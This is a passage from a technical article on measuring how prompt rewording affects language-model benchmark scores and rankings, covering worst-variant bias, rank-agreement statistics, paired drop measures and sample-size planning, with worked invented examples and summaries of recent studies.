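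Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that no person validated the checks. When they used a different language model to check the rewordings and mark the answers, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to 36.2%. The order of the models by this measure hardly changed, so the comparison between models is more trustworthy than the scores.

Thakur and colleagues also found that models largely agree on which types of rewording do the most damage, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. This is compatible with the results of Cao and colleagues, who compared individual paraphrases of single requests, because Thakur and colleagues averaged each type over many problems. Averaging removes much of the noise, and a type that often garbles the problem will hurt every model. An evaluator may be able to predict which kinds of rewording are risky,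 but not which paraphrase of a particular question will fail.

*Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) instead uses whole-test scores to assess whether small language models are good enough for routine jobs inside an AI agent. It tests each model with its original prompt and three paraphrases. On one task, no model's score moved by more than 0.054 across the four wordings, and Qwen3-8B came closest to the required score of 0.656, with 0.648. Readers can check the paper's claim that the models fall short by looking at the highest variant score, whereas a claim that a model is good enough should be checked against its lowest.

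### Why the minimum is too low

Luck biases the lowest score downwards, just as it biases the best score upwards. Suppose that $K$ variants all have the same true accuracy $a$, and that their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error $\sigma$. The expected minimum is then

$$E[W] = a - c_K\,\sigma$$

where $c_K$ is about 1.54 for 10 variants and 2.51 for 100. With a standard error of 3 points, as for 77% accuracy on 200 items, the lowest of 10 scores is on average 4.6 points below the true accuracy. The lowest of 100 is about 7.5 points below, even though no wording is worse than any other.

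Testing all variants on the same items reduces this bias, as it does for the best score. If the variants' errors have a correlation of 0.75, only a quarter of the variance is specific to each variant. The relevant standard error is then 1.5 points instead of 3, which halves the bias to 2.3 points for 10 variants and 3.8 for 100. The bias is even smaller when one variant is clearly worse than the others, because chance then has little effect on which one comes last.

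To correct for the bias, an evaluator can choose the worst variant on one half of the items and score it on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two scores so that every item is used. For example, suppose model B's lowest variant on the first 100 items is v8, with 73 correct answers, and v8 gets 77 on the other 100. On the second half, B's lowest variant is v4, with 75, and v4 gets 77 on the first half. The corrected score is 77%, while the plain minimum is 75%. Model A would probably stay close to 60%, because v5 is 13 points below its next-lowest variant and would almost certainly come last on both halves.

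The split-sample score has a smaller bias in the opposite direction, because half of the items may not identify the truly worst variant, and any other variant has a true accuracy at least as high. On average, the true minimum therefore lies between the plain minimum and the split-sample score, so it makes sense to report both.

Chance affects the worst-per-item score much more, because each result is a single right or wrong answer. If a model has a 95% chance of answering any item correctly, whatever the wording, ten independent calls will all be right on about 60% of items. Thakur and colleagues avoid most of this by setting the temperature to 0. An evaluator who uses a higher temperature can run the reference prompt ten times and calculate the worst-per-item score from those runs. If that score is also near 60%, the low score across prompt variants is not evidence that the model is sensitive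 to wording.

### When to report the minimum

The main argument for reporting the minimum is that it shows failures that an average hides. Model A has the highest mean in the invented table, but the minima are 60% for A, 75% for B and 70% for C, so B looks safest. A company should want to know this before choosing A if it can't control its users' wording and a bad response would be damaging.

The main argument against the worst-variant score is that it depends heavily on the choice of variants. Adding wordings can lower the minimum but never raise it, so an evaluator who tests 100 will tend to report a worse result than one who tests ten. The minimum also doesn't depend on how common each wording is. A lower quantile depends less on the number of variants, although it needs many of them to estimate well.

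The minimum can also come from a single faulty variant. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports an extreme case from a test in which models had to state their confidence as a number. Under one paraphrase, a program could extract the number from only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's outputs on SST-2, a film-review sentiment task. Under three other variants, it succeeded for 94% to 99% of outputs. The minimum over these four variants would be close to zero because of a problem with the output format.

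Suppose that the evaluator of models A, B and C set a rule before running them: two reviewers read every variant without seeing any results, and a variant that either of them rejects is removed for all models. They find that v5 is ambiguous. Without it, the results are:

| Model | Mean with v5 | Mean without v5 | Minimum with v5 | Minimum without v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79.0 | 81.1 | 60 | 73 |
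| B | 77.5 | 77.6 | 75 | 75 |
| C | 77.0 | 77.1 | 70 | 70 |

Removing one variant raises Model A's minimum by 13 points and its mean by only 2.1. Model B still has the highest minimum, but its lead over A shrinks from 15 points to 2, which is small enough to be due to chance. A also moves ahead of C.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, used a rule of this kind. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts, and two other language models judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning and the task's constraints, read naturally and changed the wording substantially. The researchers excluded any rewrite that either judge rejected on any of these points, without considering the tested models' answers, which left 262 prompts. They also read 50 of the rewrites and found no changes in meaning. Removing a variant because of its low score, by contrast,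 would raise the minimum whether or not the variant was faulty.

An evaluator who reports a minimum should therefore state how many variants were in the set and print the full text of the worst one, so that readers can judge whether the model failed on a reasonable request.

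## Does the ranking of models survive a change of wording?

In the invented table, model A ranks first under v0 and last under v5. A researcher who compares models needs to know how common such reversals are. Ranking the three models under each variant, with 1 for the best score, gives:

| Model | v0 | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 | v7 | v8 | v9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
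| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 17 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 21 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 22 |

### Measures of agreement

Kendall's tau compares two rankings by checking every pair of models. If both rankings put $P$ pairs in the same order and $Q$ pairs in opposite orders, and there are no ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

The order is A, C, B under v0 and B, C, A under v5. All three pairs are reversed, so tau is −1. When some models have equal scores, Mizrahi and colleagues use a version called tau-b:

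$$\tau_b = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T)(P+Q+U)}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking, and $U$ the number tied only in the second.

If there are no ties, the share of pairs that change order is $(1-\tau)/2$, so a tau of 0.6 means one pair in five is reversed. Tau gives every reversal the same weight. Swapping the top two models lowers it as much as swapping the 14th and 15th, and a reversal with a margin of one item counts as much as one with a margin of 17 points.

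Kendall's W measures the agreement among all $K$ variants at once. With $M$ models, let $R_m$ be the sum of model $m$'s ranks and $\bar{R}$ the average of these sums:

$$W = \frac{12\sum_m (R_m - \bar{R})^2}{K^2(M^3 - M)}$$

The sums in the table are 17, 21 and 22, with an average of 20, so $W = 12 \times (9+1+4)/(100 \times 24) = 0.07$. W is 1 if every variant gives the same ranking. For unrelated rankings it averages $1/K$, which is 0.10 for ten variants. These variants therefore agree no better than random rankings would.

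Because this baseline depends on $K$, W values from small and large variant sets are not directly comparable. The mean Spearman correlation avoids the problem. Spearman's rho for two rankings is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{M(M^2-1)}$$

where $d_m$ is the difference between model $m$'s two ranks. If there are no ties, averaging rho over all pairs of variants gives exactly $(KW-1)/(K-1)$. This is −0.03 in the example, and zero means chance agreement for any number of variants. Neither W nor the mean correlation shows where the disagreement is. One odd variant among ten can produce the same value as slight disagreement among all of them, and a stable top place can go with a chaotic middle.

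The share of variants under which each model comes first is easier to interpret: 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C. In the MMLU tests by Maia Polo and colleagues, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the highest overall score under every variant, a share of 100%. This measure depends on which other models are compared. If the evaluator added a near-copy of A, the two might split A's five first places three to two, and neither would have more than B's three.

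The share of variants under which one model beats another doesn't depend on which other models are compared. A beats B under seven variants and beats C under six, and adding a fourth model wouldn't change either count. But the share doesn't reflect the size of each win. A's one-point lead over B under v3, a difference of two items, counts as much as B's 17-point lead under v5.

### How far ahead is model A?

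An evaluator can keep the size of the wins by taking the difference between two models under each variant. From v0 to v9, A's lead over B is 6, 5, 5, 1, 9, −17, 3, −1, 8 and −4 points. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 7.6, so the standard error over ten variants is $7.6/\sqrt{10} \approx 2.4$. With only ten values, the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors each way, or 5.5 points. The same calculation for every pair gives:

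| Comparison | Variants won | Mean lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 7 of 10 | 1.5 | −4.0 to 7.0 |
| A over C | 6 of 10 | 2.0 | −3.9 to 7.9 |
| B over C | 6 of 10 | 0.5 | −4.5 to 5.5 |

All three intervals contain zero, so these variants don't establish which model is best on an average wording. The result for A and B depends heavily on v5. If the reviewers had rejected v5 as faulty before seeing any scores, A's mean lead would be 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 6.8. (Someone who chose a variant after seeing the scores could put any of the three models first.)

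These intervals treat the variants as a random sample of wordings but keep the 200 items fixed. A claim about new questions must also allow for the choice of items. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which ranks models on identifying the meaning of a word in context, does this with a paired bootstrap. The bootstrap repeatedly draws a random sample of items with replacement and recalculates both models' accuracies on it. Using the same sample for both models matters because the same items are often hard for both, and that shared difficulty cancels out in the difference. With a crossed design, an evaluator can resample variants and items together and take the middle 95% of the resulting differences.

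### Near-ties look like sensitivity to wording

Rankings can differ between prompt variants even when no model is better suited to one wording than another. Rewording a prompt often changes some of a model's answers without changing its expected score, and a few changed answers are enough to reverse the order of two models with nearly equal scores.

Suppose that model X is one point ahead of model Y on a 200-item benchmark, averaged over many wordings. Each model's score on a variant also varies by chance, independently of the other's, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of $1.5\sqrt{2} \approx 2.1$ points, and X comes first under 68% of variants. The table shows how this percentage changes with a larger gap or more items.

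| True gap (points) | Items | Variants with X ahead | Expected W, ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 68% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 93% | 0.77 |
| 5 | 200 | 99% | 0.97 |

The models are equally insensitive to wording in all three rows. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, derives a related result, that the expected tau between two benchmarks of equal size rises with the gaps between models and falls with the noise. As the benchmarks grow, the remaining disagreement comes from the pair of models that is hardest to separate.

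Chance can also make a ranking look too stable. All variants normally use the same items, so a model that happens to do well on those items has an advantage under every wording. W may then be close to 1 even though the order would change with a new set of items.

To judge an observed tau or W, an evaluator needs to know what chance alone would produce. *BenchBrowser* (2026) estimates this for item sampling by drawing two random subsets of a benchmark's items, ranking the models on each, and calculating tau between the rankings. *Benchmark^2* (2026) draws 100 samples, averages tau over all pairs, and classes values above 0.7 as high. A fixed threshold is a poor guide because a benchmark can pass it simply by including models whose scores are far apart.

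With a crossed design, the evaluator can test for an effect of wording more directly:

1. Calculate W from the real results.
2. For each model and item, shuffle the $K$ results among the variants. Each model keeps its overall accuracy and each item its difficulty, but any link with the wording disappears.
3. Recalculate W, and repeat the shuffling 1,000 times.
4. If the real W is lower than at least 95% of the shuffled values, the wording changes the order of the models by more than chance would.

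### Older models on 39 tasks

The study by Mizrahi and colleagues covers 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million model outputs. The main part used 16 open models with 80 million to 15 billion parameters. The other four models, all from OpenAI, were only in a small separate test.

The tasks came from three benchmarks. Mizrahi and colleagues chose the ten LMENTRY tasks with the lowest scores in the original LMENTRY paper, expecting these to show differences between models most clearly. They added 15 tasks from BIG-bench Hard, where they tested only the 11 largest models because all the models struggled. In these main runs, they tested each template on 100 random items per task where that many were available. The other 14 tasks came from BIG-bench Lite, a broader selection from BIG-bench. For these they used 7 to 12 templates per task that people had written after the models were trained,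 so the models couldn't have seen them.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Lowest W | Median W | Highest W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMENTRY | 10 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 15 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| BIG-bench Lite | 14 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

With around 200 templates per task, the chance baseline for the first two benchmarks is close to zero, and W is almost the same as the mean Spearman correlation. A ranking from one LMENTRY template was therefore a poor guide to the ranking from another. The lowest W, 0.27, was for the task of writing a word without a given letter. That task apparently had only 26 items, so chance probably explains much of the disagreement. Many LLaMA-based models also scored close to zero under a large share of the LMENTRY templates, which produces ties. Ties lower W, and the formula Mizrahi and colleagues print doesn't correct for them.

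In 15 of the 25 LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard tasks, at least one pair of templates had a negative tau, meaning that most pairs of models swapped order between the two templates. On one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp ranked first with one template and ninth with another. However, a task with 240 templates has 28,680 pairs, and the worst of so many will show poor agreement even if typical agreement is good. The W values are better evidence because they reflect all the templates.

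Mizrahi and colleagues also report a Friedman test, which found significant differences between templates on 21 of the 25 tasks. This shows that some templates lead to higher scores than others, but not that the ranking of models changes, since a template could lower every model's score by ten points without affecting their order.

These models are several generations old and could barely do some of the tasks, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. It gives good reason to distrust rankings of weak models that rely on a single template, but it doesn't show how stable the rankings of current models are.

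### Evidence from 2026

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 15 of the 39 models in *MÖVE*, their German-language benchmark for the public sector, with three prompts for summarising EU legal documents. The dataset has 850 summaries. One prompt was generic, another added a role and some context, and the most specific asked for four sections modelled on the format of the reference summaries. The paper prints the generic prompt as "Translate the following text", presumably a slip for "Summarize", since scores with it were nearly as high as with the others. The specific prompt gives the model useful information about the expected answer, so the three prompts are not true paraphrases.

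They scored the summaries with BERTScore F1 and SemScore, which use language-model representations to compare a summary with the reference, and with a judging model that assesses factual correctness. The table shows Kendall's tau averaged over the three pairs of prompts.

| Score | Mean tau |
|---|---|
| BERTScore F1 | 0.505 |
| SemScore | 0.644 |
| Factual correctness | 0.695 |
| Average of the three taus | 0.615 |
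| Ranking by the composite score | 0.683 |

A tau of 0.683 means that about 17 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. Models moved by up to seven places on the composite score and up to ten on BERTScore F1. The ranking by factual correctness alone was slightly more stable than the composite ranking, although Dalerci and colleagues conclude that combining the scores gives a more stable ranking than any single score.

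The rank shifts look larger than the score changes that caused them. The best and worst models differed by 0.242 in composite score, an average gap of 0.017 between neighbours. The median model's score moved by 0.034 across the three prompts. That is only 14% of the range but twice the average gap, so a typical change could move a model past several others. Most changes in order occurred in the middle of the ranking, where scores are close, while the top and bottom groups stayed apart. Dalerci and colleagues therefore recommend treating the rankings as broad tiers.

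*AlienBench*, which asks models to invent alien creatures, tests more recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It set two conditions in advance for calling a pair of wordings stable. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings of ten models had to be at least 0.9, and the models' scores had to differ between the two wordings by no more than 1.0 point on average on the ten-point scale. Only one of the 15 pairs formed from the six wordings met both conditions. The correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75 and a mean of 0.76, which corresponds to a Kendall's W of 0.80.

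The two conditions detect different problems. One rewording replaced "creature" with "organism" and "an alien planet" with "a planet other than Earth", among other changes. It raised every model's score, by 2.38 points on average, but the ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the original. A reader who saw only the correlation would miss that scores from the two wordings are not comparable.

Chance probably explains much of the disagreement between the *AlienBench* rankings. Each model wrote only ten descriptions for each rewording, and three models scored between 3.07 and 3.20 with the original prompt. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations suggests that scores from two runs of the original prompt, each with ten descriptions per model, would have a correlation of about 0.84. Many pairs would therefore miss the 0.9 threshold even if the wording had no effect. The changes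 in score are harder to attribute to chance, which would produce an average difference of about 0.6 points, compared with the observed median of 1.21. *AlienBench* is therefore stronger evidence that wording changes scores than that it changes the ranking of models.

The top and bottom places were fairly stable. Ministral 3 14B came first under four of the six wordings and Mistral Large 4 under the other two, while GPT-6 Luna came last under five.

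### Rewording the judge's prompt

When a second language model marks the answers, the wording of its prompt can also change the ranking. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) compared four models using five wordings of the judge's instructions. The study used 100 samples per task and averaged the results over three sets of samples.

| Task | Mean tau |
|---|---|
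| Everyday dialogue (DailyDialog) | 1.00 |
| Dialogue quality (Topical-Chat) | 0.83 |
| Dialogue with personas | 0.80 |
| Summary quality (SummEval) | 0.64 |
| Correct answers to questions (SQuAD v2) | 0.18 |

On SQuAD v2, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth. A tau of 0.18 means that about 41% of model pairs changed order between two wordings. Four models form only six pairs, so each reversal has a large effect on tau.

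It seems odd that the ranking was least stable on the task with the most objective answers. The judges' individual marks were actually more consistent there. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of marks, averaged 0.47 for correctness and 0.28 for the general quality prompts used on everyday dialogue. The likeliest explanation is that the four models are close together on short factual questions and further apart on dialogue, so that small changes in marking reverse the order in one case but not in the other. Subasic and colleagues show that the choice of judge prompt can decide which model wins, but a low tau on one task is weak evidence that the judge is unreliable. (Rank correlations can also rise when an evaluator changes the scorer, if the old one was marking correct answers wrong.)

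### Why a high correlation doesn't settle first place

Most pairs of models in a long list are easy to order, and these pairs dominate any rank correlation. If two wordings rank 20 models identically except that the top two swap places, Spearman's rho is 0.998. Even if the second wording reverses the top five, rho is still 0.97. With only three models, swapping the top two lowers rho to 0.5.

A high correlation between two rankings can still leave the order of similar models uncertain. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a shortened benchmark for retrieval models, produces rankings that have a Spearman correlation above 0.97 with those of three full-sized benchmarks, over 18 to 24 models. The paper still recommends the full tasks for distinguishing between models with similar scores. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict the effects of changes at companies, reports a correlation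 of 0.92 between two rankings of 12 models. However, a separate test of whether the models differed at all on the real company changes gave a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence for any particular difference was limited.

An evaluator who wants to know about the top two models should therefore report the difference between those two, with an interval. For a longer list, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, turn such comparisons into a range of plausible ranks for each model:

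1. Compare the model with every other model in a paired test on the same data.
2. Apply Holm's correction, which demands stronger evidence when there are more comparisons.
3. Count the models that are significantly better and those that are significantly worse.
4. If $b$ models are better and $w$ are worse, the plausible ranks run from $b+1$ to $M-w$.

In the invented example, no two models differ significantly over the ten variants. A, B and C could each rank anywhere from first to third, so a report should put them in one group.

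A common shortcut is to resample the data, rank the models each time, and report each model's range of ranks. In simulations, Neuhof and Benjamini found that these ranges covered the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were, which is when readers most need to know that a ranking is uncertain. Their own method reached 98% even with ties.

*MÖVE* groups models by a different rule, placing a model in the top tier if its 95% interval overlaps the leader's. On question answering, this puts 16 of the 39 models in the top tier, and only 2 of the 38 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking have intervals that don't overlap. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, the intervals stop overlapping at a gap of 3.9 standard errors, but a single test of the difference needs a gap of only 2.8. Paired tests might therefore separate some of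 the 16 models from the leader. The intervals also hold the prompt fixed, so they don't show which models would stay in the top tier under another wording.

Neuhof and Benjamini combine the rank ranges from several tasks into a single range that should contain a model's rank on a new task. An evaluator could treat each wording as a task and get a range for a new wording, provided the wordings are independent draws from one population. The method needs more wordings than most evaluations have. With ten wordings and a 95% interval for each, it can guarantee only about 77% coverage, and guaranteeing 90% takes about 39 wordings.

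## How is the loss from a reference prompt to a reworded one measured?

Many robustness studies run the same model under a reference prompt, usually the benchmark's original wording, and then under a changed prompt, and report how far the score falls. When both runs use the same items, this loss is the paired degradation.

### Drops, surviving answers and flips

The absolute drop is the reference score minus the score under the changed wording, in percentage points. The relative drop divides this by the reference score:

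$$\text{absolute drop} = S(m,v_0) - S(m,v), \qquad \text{relative drop} = 1 - \frac{S(m,v)}{S(m,v_0)}$$

For the three invented models, comparing v0 with the mean of the other nine variants gives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score under v0 (%) | 84 | 78 | 80 |
| Mean of v1 to v9 (%) | 78.4 | 77.4 | 76.7 |
| Absolute drop (points) | 5.6 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Relative drop | 6.6% | 0.7% | 4.2% |

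Model A loses most by either measure, but v5 alone accounts for almost half of its loss. A's median loss over the nine variants is only 3 points.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, introduced the relative drop, which they called the performance drop rate, to put tasks with different scoring rules, such as classification and translation, on a common scale. They used seven methods to change prompts, from typing errors to irrelevant added sentences, and produced 4,788 changed prompts for 13 datasets. Two methods that replace words with near-synonyms caused the largest average relative drops, 31% and 33%. (The paper's introduction gives 39% for these methods, which doesn't match its table.) Both methods search for replacements that make the model fail, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical loss. The results are also hard to compare between models. GPT-4's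 average drop was 8% and ChatGPT's was 18%, but Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with prompts optimised against ChatGPT, because a separate search for GPT-4 would have cost too much.

Both kinds of drop are net figures, in which newly right answers offset newly wrong ones. An evaluator with item-level results can separate the two. Let $R$ be the number of items the model gets right under both prompts, $L$ the number that go from right to wrong, and $G$ the number that go from wrong to right. Then

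$$\text{share of right answers that survive} = \frac{R}{R+L}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{L+G}{n}$$

Some papers report the share of correct answers that become wrong when the prompt is reworded. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) lists this measure as the attack success rate.

### Why pairing matters

Model A answers 168 of the 200 items correctly under v0 and 146 under v9. The item-level results are:

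| | Right under v9 | Wrong under v9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under v0 | 134 | 34 | 168 |
| Wrong under v0 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 146 | 54 | 200 |

The net loss is 22 items, or 11 points, but 46 items changed, so the flip rate is 23%. Of the 168 answers that were right under the reference prompt, 134 (80%) stay right after rewording, so the attack success rate is 20%. The relative drop is only 13% because it subtracts the 12 answers A gained from the 34 it lost. A company that changes the prompt in a working product should look at the 34 lost answers, since its customers may already rely on them.

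Pairing also makes the estimate of the loss more precise. Give each item a value of 1 if the model loses it, −1 if the model gains it and 0 if nothing changes. The average of these values is the absolute drop, and their variance is the flip rate minus the square of the drop. The standard error is therefore

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{L+G}{n} - \left(\frac{L-G}{n}\right)^2\right)}$$

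For model A, this is $\sqrt{(0.23 - 0.0121)/200} \approx 0.033$, or 3.3 points, and the 95% interval for the loss is about 4.5 to 17.5 points. An evaluator with only the two scores would have to treat the runs as separate samples and add their variances, which gives $\sqrt{(0.84 \times 0.16 + 0.73 \times 0.27)/200}$, or 4.1 points, and an interval from 3 to 19. The paired error is smaller because the same items tend to be hard under both prompts. If A's results under v0 and v9 had been unrelated, about 69 items would have flipped instead of 46, and the two formulas would have agreed.

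McNemar's test checks whether losses are more common than gains. It ignores the items that didn't change. If v9 were neither better nor worse than v0, the 46 flips should split roughly evenly. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(L-G)^2}{L+G} = \frac{22^2}{46} \approx 10.5$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and 10.5 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001. With few flips, an exact binomial calculation is safer.

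The same net loss is more convincing when fewer answers flip. If A had lost 22 answers under v9 and gained none, the drop would still be 11 points, but the standard error would be 2.2 points and the test statistic 22.

### Items that come in groups

These formulas assume that the items are independent. Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same text, and a new wording may affect all of them together. The evaluator should then add up the differences within each group before squaring them:

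$$SE_{\text{grouped}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g \left(\sum_{i \in g}(D_i - \bar{D})\right)^2}$$

Here $D_i$ is the value for item $i$ (1, 0 or −1), and $\bar{D}$ is the average over all items. If every group contains a single item, the result is the same as before.

When each group has $k$ items and the differences within a group have correlation $r$, the variance grows by a factor of about $1 + (k-1)r$. Suppose the 200 items are five questions on each of 40 texts, and $r$ is 0.2. The factor is 1.8, so A's standard error rises from 3.3 to 4.4 points. Dividing the McNemar statistic by the same factor gives 5.8, which is still significant. A bootstrap that resamples whole texts would give a similar answer. Neither approach is reliable with only about ten groups.

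This adjustment is for groups that are themselves a sample, such as texts the benchmark's builders happened to choose. MMLU always has the same 57 subjects, so someone who wants the loss on MMLU can calculate the variance within each subject and combine the results.

### How many items a drop requires

An evaluator can estimate the smallest detectable drop before running anything. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapt a classical formula for comparing a model with a compressed copy of itself. It works equally well for two prompts, because each item again gives a pair of results. With $n$ items and a flip rate of $f$, the smallest drop that a test can be expected to detect is about

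$$\delta = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}$$

The factor 2.80 corresponds to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size. Solving for $n$ gives the number of items required:

| Flip rate | 1-point drop | 3-point drop | 5-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,920 | 436 | 157 |
| 10% | 7,840 | 871 | 314 |
| 20% | 15,680 | 1,742 | 627 |

With 200 items and a flip rate of 10%, the limit is 6.3 points. At A's flip rate of 23%, it is 9.5 points, so even the 11-point loss under v9 exceeds it by only 1.5 points. A test of this size therefore can't distinguish a 3-point loss from no loss.

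The flip rates in the table are assumptions. Zhuang and colleagues did not keep item-level results from their own tests, so they could not measure a flip rate. They recommend writing down an upper limit for the flip rate in advance and checking it against the observed rate. A pilot run with one inexpensive model would provide a starting value. They advise evaluators to describe a drop below the limit as undetectable at that sample size, not as small.

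### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) rely heavily on McNemar's test in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, which compares two kinds of rewording. They used Llama 3.3 70B to write two new versions of each of three benchmarks. One version replaced words with synonyms, and the other rearranged sentences, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones. The benchmarks were MMLU; 1,000 questions sampled from SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage; and AMEGA, which has 135 open questions about 20 clinical cases. They then ran 23 models on every version at temperature 0. The table shows the average drops.

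| Benchmark and score | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy (points) | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD, word overlap with the answer (points) | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA, score out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

On MMLU, the loss from synonyms was significant at the 0.1% level for 22 of the 23 models, including Llama-3.2-1B, which lost only 0.9 points. With almost 16,000 questions, the test detects very small effects, so the size of the drop is more informative than the p-value. On AMEGA, the p-values may be too low because the 1,337 criteria that a language model uses to mark the answers all belong to the same 20 cases and so are not independent.

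On SQuAD, rearranging the sentences lowered the exact-match scores of Mistral Small 3.2 and GPT-OSS-20B by 1.9 points each, but the loss was significant only for Mistral Small. A net loss of 19 answers out of 1,000 passes the 3.84 threshold for significance only if fewer than about 94 answers flipped between correct and incorrect, so GPT-OSS-20B probably had more flips in both directions.

Much of the gap on MMLU may have arisen because some synonyms changed the question, which is a simpler explanation than Kostić and colleagues' conclusion that models depend more on surface word patterns than on grammatical structure. In the paper's example, from psychology, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", and "Expectancy-value", the name of a theory, became "Anticipation-benefit". A student who had learned the standard terms might also get this wrong. Rearranging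 a sentence leaves its terms intact. On SQuAD, where the rewriting instructions protected the answer phrase, synonyms lowered performance only slightly more than rearrangement did.

On MMLU, Kendall's tau between the original ranking and the ranking with synonyms was 0.98. Most models lost similar amounts, so a large drop barely changed their order. On the other two benchmarks, tau was between 0.87 and 0.93 for the two kinds of rewording.

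### The denominator can reverse a comparison

The published MMLU scores also show how much the apparent size of a loss depends on the way an evaluator expresses it. The table gives the effect of synonyms on three of the models. The fifth column is calculated after subtracting 25 points from the original score to allow for guessing.

| Model | Original accuracy | Drop (points) | Relative drop | Relative drop above guessing | Increase in error rate |
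|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 9.7 | 11.3% | 16% | 70% |
| Ministral-8B | 61.7% | 7.6 | 12.3% | 21% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.7% | 0.9 | 3.5% | 129% | 1% |

GPT-OSS-120B loses more points than Ministral-8B but a smaller share of its score. Relative drops make strong models look better because they divide the same loss by a higher score. A five-point loss is a relative drop of 5.6% from a score of 90% but 12.5% from a score of 40%.

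Relative drops are also unstable when the denominator is close to zero. A model that falls from 4% to 2% on 200 items has a relative drop of 50% but has lost only four correct answers. Subtracting the guessing rate is reasonable in principle, but it pushes weak models' scores towards zero. Llama-3.2-1B started only 0.7 points above guessing, so its relative drop of 129% is meaningless.

When accuracy is near 100%, a small relative drop can also hide a large increase in errors. A fall from 98% to 96% is a relative drop of only 2%, but the model makes twice as many errors. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell by 11% in relative terms, while its error rate rose from 13.9% to 23.6%. If a company pays people to correct the mistakes, their workload grows by 70%.

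Low-scoring models have little accuracy to lose, which can also distort comparisons by model size. Kostić and colleagues report a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop in MMLU accuracy when words are replaced with synonyms, and conclude that larger models were less robust on this benchmark. Much of the correlation seems to come from a few very small models that started with low scores. All 18 models that scored above 60% lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, and Qwen3-4B and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B both lost 9.7.

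A drop can shrink simply because the reference score falls, so a method for making a model more robust could appear to work when it has only made the model worse. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) compares such methods by the relative drop and also reports that they left accuracy under the clean prompts almost unchanged. Reporting both scores next to any drop lets readers check for this problem and calculate whichever measure they prefer.

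### A robustness score for agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, convert the relative drop into a score between 0 and 1:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with reworded tasks}}{\text{accuracy with original tasks}},\ 1\right)$$

A relative drop of 10% gives a score of 0.90, and any gain counts as 1. The evaluation covered 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that need web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and the version of τ-bench used has 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted every original task five times. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The score therefore combines sensitivity to paraphrase and to typing errors.

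The models differed more in this score than in their robustness to tool failures or changes in data formats. Most frontier models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several models had large drops on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench allows few valid sequences of actions, which limits the harm from a misreading. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a completely different web search.

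The cap at 1 makes the score too low on average when the results are noisy. Suppose wording has no effect on an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, but chance moves its reworded score to 57% in half of all evaluations and to 63% in the other half. The robustness score is then 0.95 or 1, which averages 0.975, even though the average loss is zero. The bias is a bigger concern on τ-bench, where one task is worth almost 4 points.

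The cap also hides rewordings that make a task easier. One task in the paper is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and names Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the city. An uncapped ratio would at least show an agent doing suspiciously well on the reworded tasks.

### When the reference prompt has an advantage

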